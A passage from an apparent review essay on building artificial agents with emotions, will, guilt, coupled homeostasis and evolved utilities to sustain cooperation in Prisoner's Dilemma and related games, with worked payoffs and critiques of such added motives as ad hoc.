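In a population where nearly everybody cooperates, an agent's latest payoff and average payoff are both about 3, so the gap between them is about 0. Each encounter therefore raises its mood by 3, and an agent that starts at 50 passes 90 after 14 encounters. From then on it cooperates with everybody, including Oracles. If an Oracle with an average of 5 exploits an agent with a mood of 90 and an average of 3, the agent's mood falls by only 0.2, because it loses 3 points for the disappointing payoff, gains 3 for its average and loses 0.1 × 2 for the inequality.

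Moody agents are therefore not evolutionarily stable, although they do better than purely emotional agents when they play among themselves. Collenette's doctoral thesis, *Simulated Emotions and Mood in a Mobile Agent Society*, concludes that the emotional agents traded cooperation for stability. Moody agents can create cooperation where there was none, but they risk getting nothing in return.

A newer model combines mood with deliberation. The Russian science site Naked Science, in *Выиграть — не значит быть довольным* ("Winning Does Not Mean Being Satisfied"), describes agents that Dmitry Pavlyuchenkov and Dmitry Gubanov presented at a 2026 conference. The agents judge each outcome by its material gain, its fairness, how the partner treated them and how vulnerable it left them. These judgements change an agent's mood and tiredness. A fast network proposes an impulsive action, which the agent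 carries out if its emotion is strong enough. Tiredness lowers that threshold. If the emotion is too weak, a slower network, trained to improve the agent's overall inner state, can overrule the impulse.

Against a partner that always defected, agents with both networks cooperated in 18.2 per cent of rounds in the first third of a match and 3.0 per cent in the last third. The cooperation rate of purely emotional agents rose from 37.9 to 42.4 per cent. An emotion protects an agent only if it responds to the right events, as anger does in Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' model.

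### Will: holding to a choice

Emotional agents change course in response to events. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep pursuing a chosen target. At each step, an agent with "will" takes the action it expects to bring it closest to its target, regardless of how the costs and benefits have changed. Will adds no term to the agent's utility, so a successful hunt is worth the same as before. The agent only stops recalculating whether to continue. Will is therefore not an internal motive like guilt, which changes what an outcome is worth.

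This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the problem is the value of the outcomes. Huang and colleagues analyse a large population in which some agents always cooperate by will and the rest follow their payoffs, which leads them all to defect. If 20 per cent are willed cooperators in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, each cooperator averages 0.6 a round and each defector averages 1.8. The willed agents keep some cooperation going, but only by letting the others exploit them.

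In an assurance game, when enough agents cooperate through will, the others start cooperating too. A guilt cost of 3 creates such a game, in which half the population is enough. Guilt can thus make cooperation worthwhile when enough others cooperate, and will can provide those initial cooperators.

Huang and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt on a 20 by 20 grid, where a hare was worth 1 and a stag was worth 5 to each hunter it required. Willed stag hunters helped the group most when a stag required five or six hunters. When a stag required only two, willed hunters lowered the group's payoff because agents that kept recalculating could already coordinate and were more flexible. In a further test that evolved the best mixture of strong and weak wills, strong-willed agents usually earned less than weak-willed ones.

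The researchers assigned the targets in those tests, but in another the agents chose their own, and catching a stag required four hunters. The scores below are the group's payoff on a normalised scale, averaged over 300 runs.

| When the agents recalculated | Stag worth 10 to each hunter | Stag worth 50 to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| In half the steps, spread out | 0.577 | 0.700 |
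| In a tenth of the steps, spread out | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Only once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

When the stag was worth 50, agents that never reconsidered their first decision did best. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because agents that keep recalculating react to chance events and abandon joint hunts too early, while committed agents are easier for others to predict. But the advantage disappeared when the stag was worth 10, and even at 50, recalculating less often did not steadily improve results. The calculating agents also based each decision on only 15 simulated futures, so they may sometimes have changed course because of poor estimates that better planning would correct.

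### Feeling a partner's distress

For an agent to help a partner that is in trouble and has nothing to offer, the partner's condition has to matter to the agent. Anger and will don't produce this kind of help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave learning agents a simulated body with an energy level to keep near a healthy value. An agent's discomfort grows as its energy moves away from that value, and its reward at each step is proportional to the drop in its discomfort.

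The first environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its Partner, which can do nothing for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

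Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first knew and cared only about its own energy. The second could also observe the Partner's energy. The third could not, but its discomfort was coupled to the Partner's:

total discomfort = own discomfort + 0.5 × Partner's discomfort

The fourth combined observation with coupling. These weights have the same proportions as a concern weight of one third.

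Discomfort is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Passing food reduces the Partner's discomfort by about 2.94, which a coupled Possessor counts as 1.47. Not eating gives the Possessor a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, which adds 0.29 to its own discomfort on average, so it does better to pass the food. If both have low energy, a coupled Possessor gets immediate relief of 2.94 from eating and 1.47 from passing the food, so it does better to feed itself first. A Possessor without coupling gets no relief from passing food, even if it can see that the Partner has low energy.

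Possessors that only observed the Partner did no better than those that had no information about it, and episodes stayed short. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive much longer. Those that could not observe the Partner learned to pass food very often to be safe, while those that could were better at passing it when the Partner needed it.

The results were the same in two larger environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely in an open field, but an accident could drop an agent's energy to −0.7, leaving it unable to move. An episode ended if either agent's energy fell below −1, so at the normal loss of 0.001 per step, an injured agent's partner had 300 steps to bring food. Coupled agents learned to do this, unlike agents that only observed their partners.

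Unlike the fixed concern weights of the previous section, coupling responds to need. In the two larger environments, discomfort is the square of the distance from a healthy energy of 0, and a meal adds 0.1. A meal that raises a partner from −0.5 to −0.4 reduces its discomfort by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. A meal that raises it from −0.1 to 0 reduces discomfort by only 0.01, and feeding a partner already at 0 increases its discomfort. An agent that only counted its partner's meals would value all three meals equally.

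In the earlier experiments, the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then hid it and gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression and applied the same method to the Partner's expression. In the row of five positions, pairs with a coupled Possessor survived for 2,147 steps on average, and pairs whose coupled Possessor also used the expression as an observation survived for 2,625 or 2,812, depending on the version. Pairs whose Possessor only observed the expression survived for 356 or 342. A Partner that starts at 0, loses 0.003 per step and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only observed hardly fed it.

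This method relies on both agents expressing their energy in the same way, which agents from different designers may not do. The design of the reward also helps explain why observation alone failed. Each reward is a fall in discomfort, so, ignoring discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the discomfort at the start minus the discomfort at the end. A selfish agent therefore gains almost nothing by making the episode last longer. If it had needed its Partner alive for its own benefit, it could have used the observation.

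### Are these only rules with emotional names?

A sceptic can object that these agents follow ordinary rules that a programmer has labelled with emotional words. The best example is Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' agent with both thresholds set to 1. If it starts by cooperating, it makes the same moves as tit for tat. In five matches against a random opponent, both scored 462, 466, 448, 445 and 424. Once we know that the agent plays tit for tat, calling it angry doesn't help us predict its moves.

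Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues take a functional view of emotion, which they trace to the psychologist Nico Frijda. On this view, a state counts as anger because of the events that cause it and the behaviour it motivates. A number that rises when a partner defects and leads to retaliation plays part of anger's role, whether or not the program feels anything. Naked Science notes that the results from the agents with mood and tiredness do not prove any likeness to human emotion.

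The functional view justifies using the word "emotion", but the emotion must still explain something that a list of moves would not. The two thresholds do this to some extent, since a single mechanism produces nine characters and accounts for their different results. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, the switch from defection to cooperation is part of the strategy, so it cannot be evidence that guilt causes the switch. The model does explain when a population will keep agents that make this switch. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* defends such models on the grounds that they can establish when guilt benefits the individual that feels it.

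Yoshida and Man's agents are the best answer to the sceptic, because they learned to help without being given a rule for helping. Each had a state to regulate and a link to its partner's state. In one environment they learned to carry food to a trapped partner, and in another to rescue an injured one. They are also the clearest case here of cooperation through utility maximisation, because they help in order to reduce their own discomfort. The agents with gratitude and anger, by contrast, never weigh one outcome against another. However, the researchers themselves chose the link and its strength of 0.5.

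## Whether an added motive is just another ad hoc device

Yoshida and Man decided how much one agent's discomfort should count for the other. Designers who wanted cooperation likewise added most of the motives described so far, and chose strengths that would produce it. A critic can say that this is no better than rewarding agents for cooperating.

### The case against added motives

The game theorist Ken Binmore goes further and denies that there was a problem to solve. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) treats the numbers in a Prisoner's Dilemma as utilities that already include everything a player cares about. A higher number for exploiting B than for cooperating with B means that A would defect if it knew B was going to cooperate. The numbers also mean that A would defect if it knew B was going to defect. Defecting is therefore A's best choice by the definition of the game,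 and no motive can change that. Binmore accepts that both players would gain if they cared more about each other, but their payoffs would then be different and they would be playing another game.

Two agents with a concern weight of 0.5, for example, have no reason to defect in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. By Binmore's definition, the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma for them, so their cooperation does not solve one.

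*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) separates two claims in Binmore's work. The first is that a theorist must put every motive into the payoffs before analysing a game, and may not add sympathy afterwards to get a different answer. Lehtinen accepts this. The second is that players' choices define their payoffs, so a player who cooperates has shown that the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lehtinen rejects this because a player in the game never gets to choose between all the outcomes. To find out whether A prefers exploiting B to cooperating with B, we would have to tell A what B had done, which would change the situation. The criticism of added motives depends only on the first claim.

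A critic can also point out that an internal guilt penalty of 2 and an external fine of 2 both reduce the value of exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 3, so a Q-learner updates its estimate with a 3 in either case. If the fine is an outside device for producing cooperation, it is hard to see why the same subtraction explains more when it happens inside the agent.

Then there is the size of the motive. Moriyama and colleagues calculated the bonus for mutual cooperation that their learners needed. If T, R, P and S are the payoffs for exploiting, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited, and α is the learning rate, the bonus must be at least

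(P − αR − (1 − α)S) / α

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and a learning rate of α = 0.25, the formula gives the bonus of 1 mentioned earlier. With α = 0.1 it gives 7, and with α = 0.5 the learners need no bonus. A designer who uses the formula has to know both the game and the learning rate, and then adds whatever bonus the learners need.

### What the critics leave open

Binmore's argument is sound if the numbers are utilities, but designers of artificial agents usually start from material payoffs. Suppose the numbers are apples in an orchard. Two selfish agents that defect collect one apple each, and two agents with a concern weight of 0.5 collect three each. The orchard is the same in both cases, and the second pair has solved the designer's problem.

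Binmore also says that maximising utility does not presuppose selfishness. He objects to people who urge others to be more trusting without asking why they should be. A programmer does not have to urge an agent to be trusting, because the programmer writes its utility function. Binmore's argument does rule out the claim that a motive makes defection irrational in a game whose payoffs already include that motive, but the case for internal motives does not need this claim.

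Guilt and fines are not interchangeable either, even though their arithmetic is the same. Guilt needs no enforcer and applies even in encounters that no contract covers, but an agent's partners cannot inspect its guilt as they could a public rule.

The complaint about size is harder to answer, because it is true of many of the examples. But a motive can be more or less ad hoc, and four questions help to place it:

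- Is there a reason to expect this motive, apart from its usefulness in producing cooperation?
- Did the designer set its strength without adjusting it to the game's payoffs?
- Does it also work in games for which nobody adjusted it?
- Did it come from anything other than the designer's wish for cooperation?

### Grounds in psychology and biology

Inequity aversion seems to have independent support because Fehr and Schmidt proposed it to explain how people behave in experiments, but Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, disputes that support. He argues that a theorist with enough parameters can fit a utility function to any consistent behaviour, and that this is a "tautological exercise" unless the function then predicts behaviour in new situations. Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have set their parameters from one kind of bargaining game and predicted the results of other games. Binmore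 cites Avner Shaked's objection that the bargaining data only narrowed the parameters to a range, so choosing values within it required information from elsewhere.

Binmore prefers to explain generosity in experiments by habit. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger had Orma villagers in East Africa play a public goods game, they contributed generously. Her assistants had immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the village collection for projects such as a school. Villagers enforce contributions to a real *harambee*, but nobody enforced them in the experiment. Binmore concludes that the players were following a norm suited to a repeated game with punishment. He adds that when people in Western experiments play repeatedly with new partners, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. If he is right, human generosity is better evidence for changing the rules of the game than for giving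 agents an added motive.

Binmore accepts that people care a little about others, which he traces to Hamilton's rule in biology. Under this rule, evolution favours helping a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, if B cooperates, A loses 2 by cooperating too, and B gains 3. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and half of 3 is only 1.5, so A would exploit a cooperative sibling. Mutual cooperation requires a relatedness of at least 2/3, which corresponds to a concern weight of 0.4.

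*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea to learning agents. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward includes the other agent's reward weighted by the similarity of their genes. In the paper's example, two players that share three of four genes no longer face a dilemma. With a weight of 3/4 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, each agent values mutual cooperation at 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 and exploiting a cooperator at 5. If the agents shared only two genes, mutual cooperation would be worth 4.5, and each would do better by exploiting the other.

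The biological theory gives a reason for the motive and also sets its strength, even where that strength is too low for cooperation. A designer who only wanted cooperation would have made the motive stronger. But software agents have no natural ancestry, so the designer still assigns their genes and can make any two agents related closely enough to cooperate.

### Strengths that need no tuning

Only some motives have to be adjusted whenever the payoffs change. The table gives the minimum strength each motive needs to make cooperating with a cooperator at least as good as exploiting it.

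| Motive | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | All payoffs multiplied by 10 | 10 added to all payoffs | Exploiting pays 5.5 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern weight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.455 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.455 |
| Guilt cost | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bonus for mutual cooperation | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |

If a designer switches from recording payoffs in euros to cents, a guilt cost of 2 has to become 200. A concern weight can stay the same because it is a proportion, but the weight may still be too low if exploitation becomes more tempting.

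A concern weight of 0.5 avoids this problem in a large class of games. An agent with that weight maximises the pair's total payoff, so if mutual cooperation brings the highest total, neither agent can gain by defecting, whatever the individual payoffs are. The choice of 0.5 also has an independent justification, because it counts both agents equally. However, it does not always get a pair out of mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, two defectors have a total of 6, and if one starts cooperating, the total falls to 5.

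*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tests how learning agents cope when payoffs change. It covers methods that adjust agents' rewards in response to what other agents do or earn. In one existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token must be worth at least 1, the value its designers used. If the payoffs were ten times larger, the token would have to be worth at least 10. Altmann and colleagues note that other methods have adopted the value of 1 without further analysis.

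In their experiments, a method that learns how much to reward other agents did well with the original payoffs but failed when the payoffs were rescaled. Agents with inequity aversion failed with both sets of payoffs. This is probably because mutual defection remains an equilibrium for them, so agents that learn to defect together have no incentive to stop. The scale of the payoffs cannot fully explain the failure, since the dislike of being ahead needed for cooperation does not depend on scale.

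Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that calculates the size of the incentive from the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own reward.

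Suppose A and B have been cooperating for a long time and A then exploits B. A reports its reward of 5, B's average is still about 3, and the difference is −2. A therefore learns from a reward of 3 instead of 5, and B from a reward of 2 instead of 0. If A keeps exploiting B, B's average falls towards 0, and so does the reward from which A learns. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies every step by ten, so the comparison between cooperating and defecting stays the same. Nobody has to choose a strength for the motive, but the agents have to report their rewards honestly, because an agent that reported 3 after earning 5 would escape the penalty.

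### Altruists with a dilemma of their own

A motive that works in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma may still fail in another kind of game. Tilley, in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, notes that altruists can face a Prisoner's Dilemma too, so altruism doesn't always solve it. This can happen in a game where each agent has some goods that it can keep or give to the other, and much of the goods' value is lost if both give them away.

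| | B keeps | B gives |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **A gives** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Selfish agents both keep their goods and get 3 each. Suppose instead that each agent cares only about the other's payoff (a concern weight of 1). A's giving raises B's payoff from 3 to 5 if B keeps, and from 0 to 1 if B gives. The same is true for B, so both give and get 1 each. Each would have preferred that both keep their goods, since the other would then have got 3.

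A concern weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to a payoff of 3 for each agent, both in this game and in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. At exactly 0.5, the two agents have the same utility, so their utilities can never form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each agent's switch to defection raised that shared utility, both would be better off under mutual defection than mutual cooperation, which a Prisoner's Dilemma rules out. Tilley describes another kind of altruism that prevents these dilemmas and distinguishes it from utilitarianism.

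### Moriyama's attempt to evolve the motive

Even a well-chosen motive may be there only because a designer wanted cooperation. Moriyama and colleagues had this worry about the bonus they had written by hand, so in 2011 they let a simulated evolution write the utility function instead. Each of 100 agents converted its material payoff r into a utility

u(r) = ar³ + br² + cr + d

with random starting values for a, b, c and d. The agents were Q-learners without memory. Every agent played 1,000 rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game against every other and learned from its own utilities. The agents with the highest total payoffs were the most likely to pass on their four numbers, with some mixing and random changes. Utility did not count towards an agent's success, so an agent could not do well merely by valuing everything highly. The researchers ran this for 10,000 generations and repeated the whole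 experiment 100 times.

In 83 of the 100 runs, the agents ended with an average payoff above 2.7 per round, so they were mostly cooperating. In the other 17, the average was about 1.4. The change usually took fewer than 100 generations.

This looks like good evidence that a motive for cooperation can arise without a designer who wants it. But the utilities that evolved were not the ones that Moriyama and colleagues had expected. These are the values for the most successful agent at the end of one run, in which it earned 2.95 per round:

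| What happened | Material payoff | Evolved utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploited a cooperator | 5 | 15.6 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 15.1 |
| Both defected | 1 | −7.8 |
| The agent was exploited | 0 | −10.0 |

The agent still liked exploiting its partner best, and still preferred mutual defection to being exploited. Its utilities form another Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that reasoned from them would defect. In 78 of the 83 successful runs, the best agent at the end did not prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. In 19 of them, agents with that preference were in the minority in every generation after the first 20. In 35 runs the whole population had the preference at some point, but in at least 30 of these the best agent at the end lacked it.

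The evolved utilities seem to help because of how the agents learn. They make exploiting a cooperator only slightly better than cooperating with one, and mutual defection far worse than either. Suppose an agent ignores future rewards, has a learning rate of 0.25, and has a low estimate for defection based on mutual defection. Three stray defections against a cooperator are enough to make defection look better under the material payoffs, compared with 14 under the evolved utilities. Mutual cooperation also restarts easily, because a single round of it after a long spell of mutual defection raises the estimate for cooperation above the estimate for defection. Moriyama and colleagues found that nearly all the evolved functions allow this kind of restart, and they suggest it as a reason for the cooperation.

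They also suspect that the form of the function contributed. A cubic curve is smooth, so when evolution raised the utility of 5, it tended to raise the utility of 3 as well. They chose a cubic as perhaps the simplest form that could represent the preferences they expected to find, and they say somebody should repeat the experiment with four independent values. The function also takes only the agent's own payoff as input, so the agents had no information about how others were doing and cannot have evolved concern for them.

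### Wang's altruists and whom they met

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave their agents this information. Groups of five agents from a population of 50 played Cleanup and Harvest, two simulated worlds much like the river-cleaning and apple-picking ones described earlier, for 1,000 steps at a time. Each agent received an inner reward on top of its reward for collecting apples. A small neural network calculated this inner reward from what all five players had recently earned, and its settings evolved.

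The result depended on how the researchers arranged the population. When they grouped agents at random and selected each agent for its own success, the inner rewards evolved to be selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without an inner reward, which ended up with nothing. They did only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not evolve among individuals that meet at random.

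They then tried two other arrangements. In the first, they ranked the agents by how cooperative each had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. Cooperative agents then met mostly each other, and the groups earned high rewards. The sorting and the inner reward were both necessary, since sorted agents without an inner reward did no better than before. In the second arrangement, all five players in a group used the same reward network. The researchers selected the networks for the group's total earnings, while still selecting the rest of each agent for its own success. This worked equally well even with random grouping, and it matched an earlier hand-made form of inequity aversion whose designers had found its strengths by trying many combinations.

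Moriyama's agents cooperated without any sorting. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction about random meetings, because the agents played each partner 1,000 times. A learner that is exploited soon stops cooperating, so an agent that was too ready to exploit its partners would have lost income. Long matches probably had some of the effect that sorting had for Wang and colleagues.

The two games also produced different motives. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks gave large weights of opposite sign to their two internal signals, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to keep others from taking too many apples. They count this as an advantage of evolution over design, since nobody could have known the right weights in advance. It also suggests that a motive evolved for one game may not suit another.

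### Whether evolution removes the designer's choice

Wang and colleagues build on earlier research by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, who asked in 2010 where an agent's rewards should come from. In their account, evolution or a designer first decides what counts as success, which they call fitness. The optimal reward is then the one that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness across the environments it may face:

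optimal reward = the r, among the rewards considered, that maximises the expected fitness of an agent that learns from r

The optimal reward may not be fitness itself. An agent with limited time or foresight may achieve higher fitness if it also finds something else rewarding, such as exploring. On this view, an internal motive is not ad hoc if it is the best available solution to a problem stated in advance, and designers can search for it systematically instead of guessing.

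But the definition also shows how much somebody has to decide before the search begins. The table compares these decisions in the evolutionary experiments.

| | Evolved utilities (2011) | Sorted groups (2018) | Shared reward network (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success for the motive | the agent's own payoff | the agent's own reward | the whole group's reward |
| Whom an agent meets | every other agent, for 1,000 rounds | agents about as cooperative as itself | random agents with the same motive |
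| What the motive can respond to | the agent's own payoff | all players' recent rewards | all players' recent rewards |
| What evolved | cooperation, usually without a preference for it | inner rewards that support cooperation | inner rewards that support cooperation |

Evolving a motive mostly moves the ad hoc element into the selection scheme rather than removing it. With the shared reward network, the researchers selected directly for what was good for the group, so they built the preference for cooperation into the measure of success instead of the motive. With sorted groups, each agent succeeded or failed by its own reward, but the researchers had to decide beforehand what counted as cooperation in each game. In Cleanup they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest they measured how far its reward fell below the average.

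Moriyama and colleagues built the least of their own preferences into selection, since they rewarded each agent only for its own payoff and did not sort the agents. Their agents also showed the least altruism. They cooperated, but most of the best ones would still have preferred to exploit a partner.

Moving the choice from a number inside the agent to a selection scheme can still be an improvement, because the scheme is easier to check against the world. If a company keeps or replaces a team of agents according to the team's results, selection by group reward describes that company's practice. Sorting is realistic too if agents can choose their partners and recognise cooperative ones. A researcher who chose a scheme because of such facts, rather than because it produced cooperation, would have a good answer to the charge that it is ad hoc, but neither experiment's scheme was chosen this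 way.

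## Whether agents that care are exploited by agents that do not

When Wang and colleagues grouped agents at random and selected each one for its own success, the inner rewards evolved to be selfish. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to explain why. An agent that defects earns 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects, so selecting agents for their own success favors defection.

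Suppose a share x of a large population always cooperates, as agents with a concern weight above 0.4 do, and the rest always defect. Pairs form at random. A cooperator earns 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 when it meets a defector, so it averages 3x. A defector earns 5 when it meets a cooperator and 1 when it meets another defector, so it averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Average of everybody |
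|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |

Defectors always earn 1 + x more than cooperators, so their lead is largest where cooperation is most common. If owners copy the programs that earn the most, the cooperators die out and everyone ends up earning 1.

Only material payoffs count here, even if an exploited agent is satisfied by its own standard. Exploitation becomes a problem when the agents belong to different owners. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse can ignore it, because the company does not mind which robot earns the points.

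### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can survive if they meet each other more often than chance would have it. Let r be the degree of assortment: with probability r an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets somebody at random. The averages become

cooperators: 3r + 3x(1 − r)

defectors: r + (1 + 4x)(1 − r)

The difference is 2r − (1 + x)(1 − r), so cooperators do better when

r > (1 + x)/(3 + x)

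The threshold for r is 1/3 when cooperators are very rare and rises to 1/2 when nearly everybody cooperates. When r is between these values, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, cooperators spread until they make up a third of the population. Assortment arises on its own when agents on a grid meet only their neighbours, and it helped guilt survive in Cimpeanu and colleagues' networks.

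Economists have studied which motives such conditions favour. In their models an agent's motives determine its choices, its choices determine its material payoff, and the material payoff determines whether its motives spread. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, surveys three decades of this research. In 2013 she and Jörgen Weibull analysed agents that cannot see each other's motives. The utility that proved stable was

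(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × what own payoff would be if the other did the same

They called an agent with this utility *homo moralis* and the weight κ its degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best for it if everyone did the same. Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the moral part of the utility is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p therefore prefers to cooperate when κ is above (1 + p)/(3 + p). This is the assortment formula with κ in place of r and p in place of x, so the motive leads an agent to cooperate under the same conditions in which cooperating gives the higher payoff.

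Concern for the partner tracks those conditions less closely. Suppose r is 0.6, which is enough for cooperators to out-earn defectors whatever their share of the population. An agent that adds 0.6 times its partner's payoff to its own values mutual cooperation at 4.8 and exploiting a cooperator at 5, so it would exploit. Assortment thus favours an internal motive that does not include the partner's payoff. Where agents meet at random and cannot see each other's motives, κ is 0, so only selfishness is stable.

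### Recognising selfish partners

Caring agents can also protect themselves by defecting against partners they recognise as selfish. Suppose they always recognise each other, and recognise a selfish partner with probability q. A caring agent then averages 3x + q(1 − x), because it earns 1 instead of 0 from a selfish partner that it recognises. A selfish agent earns 5 from a caring agent that does not recognise it and 1 from one that does. This averages 5 − 4q against caring agents, so its overall average is x(5 − 4q) + (1 − x).

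When nearly everybody is caring, the comparison is between 3 and 5 − 4q. Caring agents therefore resist selfish newcomers if q is above 1/2. To spread from a smaller share, they need

x > (1 − q)/(3q − 1)

If q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/1.4, or one seventh of the population. Below that share, caring agents lose too much to selfish agents they fail to spot. A little assortment would let them spread even when they are very rare. The assortment r has to exceed (1 − q)/(3 − q), which is 1/11 at q = 0.8 and 1/3 for agents that recognise nobody (q = 0).

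An agent with a fixed concern weight above 0.4 cannot use this defence, because it cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect. The motive has to be conditional, like guilt that follows only from defecting on a cooperator, or a dislike of unequal outcomes.

What an agent does when it is unsure also matters. The agents above cooperate with any partner they have not identified as selfish. Suppose instead that they cooperate only with partners they identify as caring, and that they recognise 30 per cent of caring partners and mistake 1 per cent of selfish ones for caring. If each agent in a pair judges the other independently, these cautious agents earn more than selfish ones once they exceed about 1.3 per cent of the population. However, two cautious agents average only 1.81 points with each other, because they often fail to recognise each other as caring.

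Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, analysed two-player games in which agents see each other's motives always, never, or with some probability in between. If motives are visible, only an efficient outcome can be stable, which in the game considered here means mutual cooperation. If they are hidden, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the material game, and here the only one is mutual defection. They found that these conclusions mostly hold when motives are almost always or almost never visible, but that even a small chance of seeing motives can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. For example, if the cautious agents never mistook a selfish partner for a caring one, they would lose nothing while rare and gain whenever two of them identified each other.

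Some signs of people's motives are hard to control. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush that exposes a lie is embarrassing, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in dealings that need trust. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a person whose face always reveals a plan to defect cannot get 5 from a wary partner, but may get 3 where a person with an unreadable face gets 1. Frank concludes that the tastes that solve such problems differ greatly from those of the usual rational chooser, because they bind people to actions that will later look unattractive.

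*Emotions Help Solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sewell, 2010) sets out the argument of Frank's later book. An emotion must be visible to influence others and credible to convince them, and the surest way to appear angry or loyal is to be so. The emotion must also be partly outside people's control, so they will sometimes act on it when this doesn't benefit them. For example, an honest disposition can lead a diner to leave a tip in a restaurant he will never visit again.

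Software has no involuntary signals like blushing, so a program can display any emotion its designer chooses. The designer of a selfish agent has a strong incentive to copy the signs that caring agents look for. Each successful imitation lowers q, and once q is below 1/2, caring agents become a smaller share of the population even if they start as almost all of it. They would need better evidence, such as a partner's record or its code.

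### When visible concern changes what the partner does

Visible motives can also change how a selfish partner behaves. Bester and Güth (1994) argue in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that whether evolution favours altruism depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. More effort by one agent makes effort more worthwhile for the other if their actions are complements, and less worthwhile if they are substitutes.

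Here is an example with complements. Two agents each choose an effort, and each earns

own effort × (12 + other's effort − 2 × own effort)

Two selfish agents, A and B, each choose an effort of 4 and earn 32. If A instead cares about B with a concern weight of 0.25, and B knows it, A raises its effort to 4.36 and B responds by raising its own to 4.09. Both earn more as a result, with A earning 32.13 and B 33.47. If B does not know about A's concern, B keeps its effort at 4 and A earns only 31.78.

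If "+ other's effort" is replaced with "− other's effort", the actions become substitutes, as when two firms sell into the same market. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 2.4 and earn 11.52. An agent with the same concern weight as before lowers its effort to 2.18, its selfish partner responds by raising its own to 2.45, and the caring agent earns only 11.31.

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) challenges the common argument that evolution must produce agents that maximise their actual payoffs. It shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player by changing how rivals act. Spite can also influence a rival, so a useful distortion need not be kind. The mechanism does not help A against a selfish partner in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because that partner defects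 whatever it knows about A. So A's visible concern can benefit A only with partners that respond to it.

### Whether a maximiser can keep its commitment

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a selfish maximiser should become conditionally cooperative if agents can recognise each other's dispositions. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those who share its disposition and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers that recognise each other earn 3 each, while two ordinary maximisers earn 1 each, so a selfish agent does better by acquiring the disposition. Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if it was rational to adopt it.

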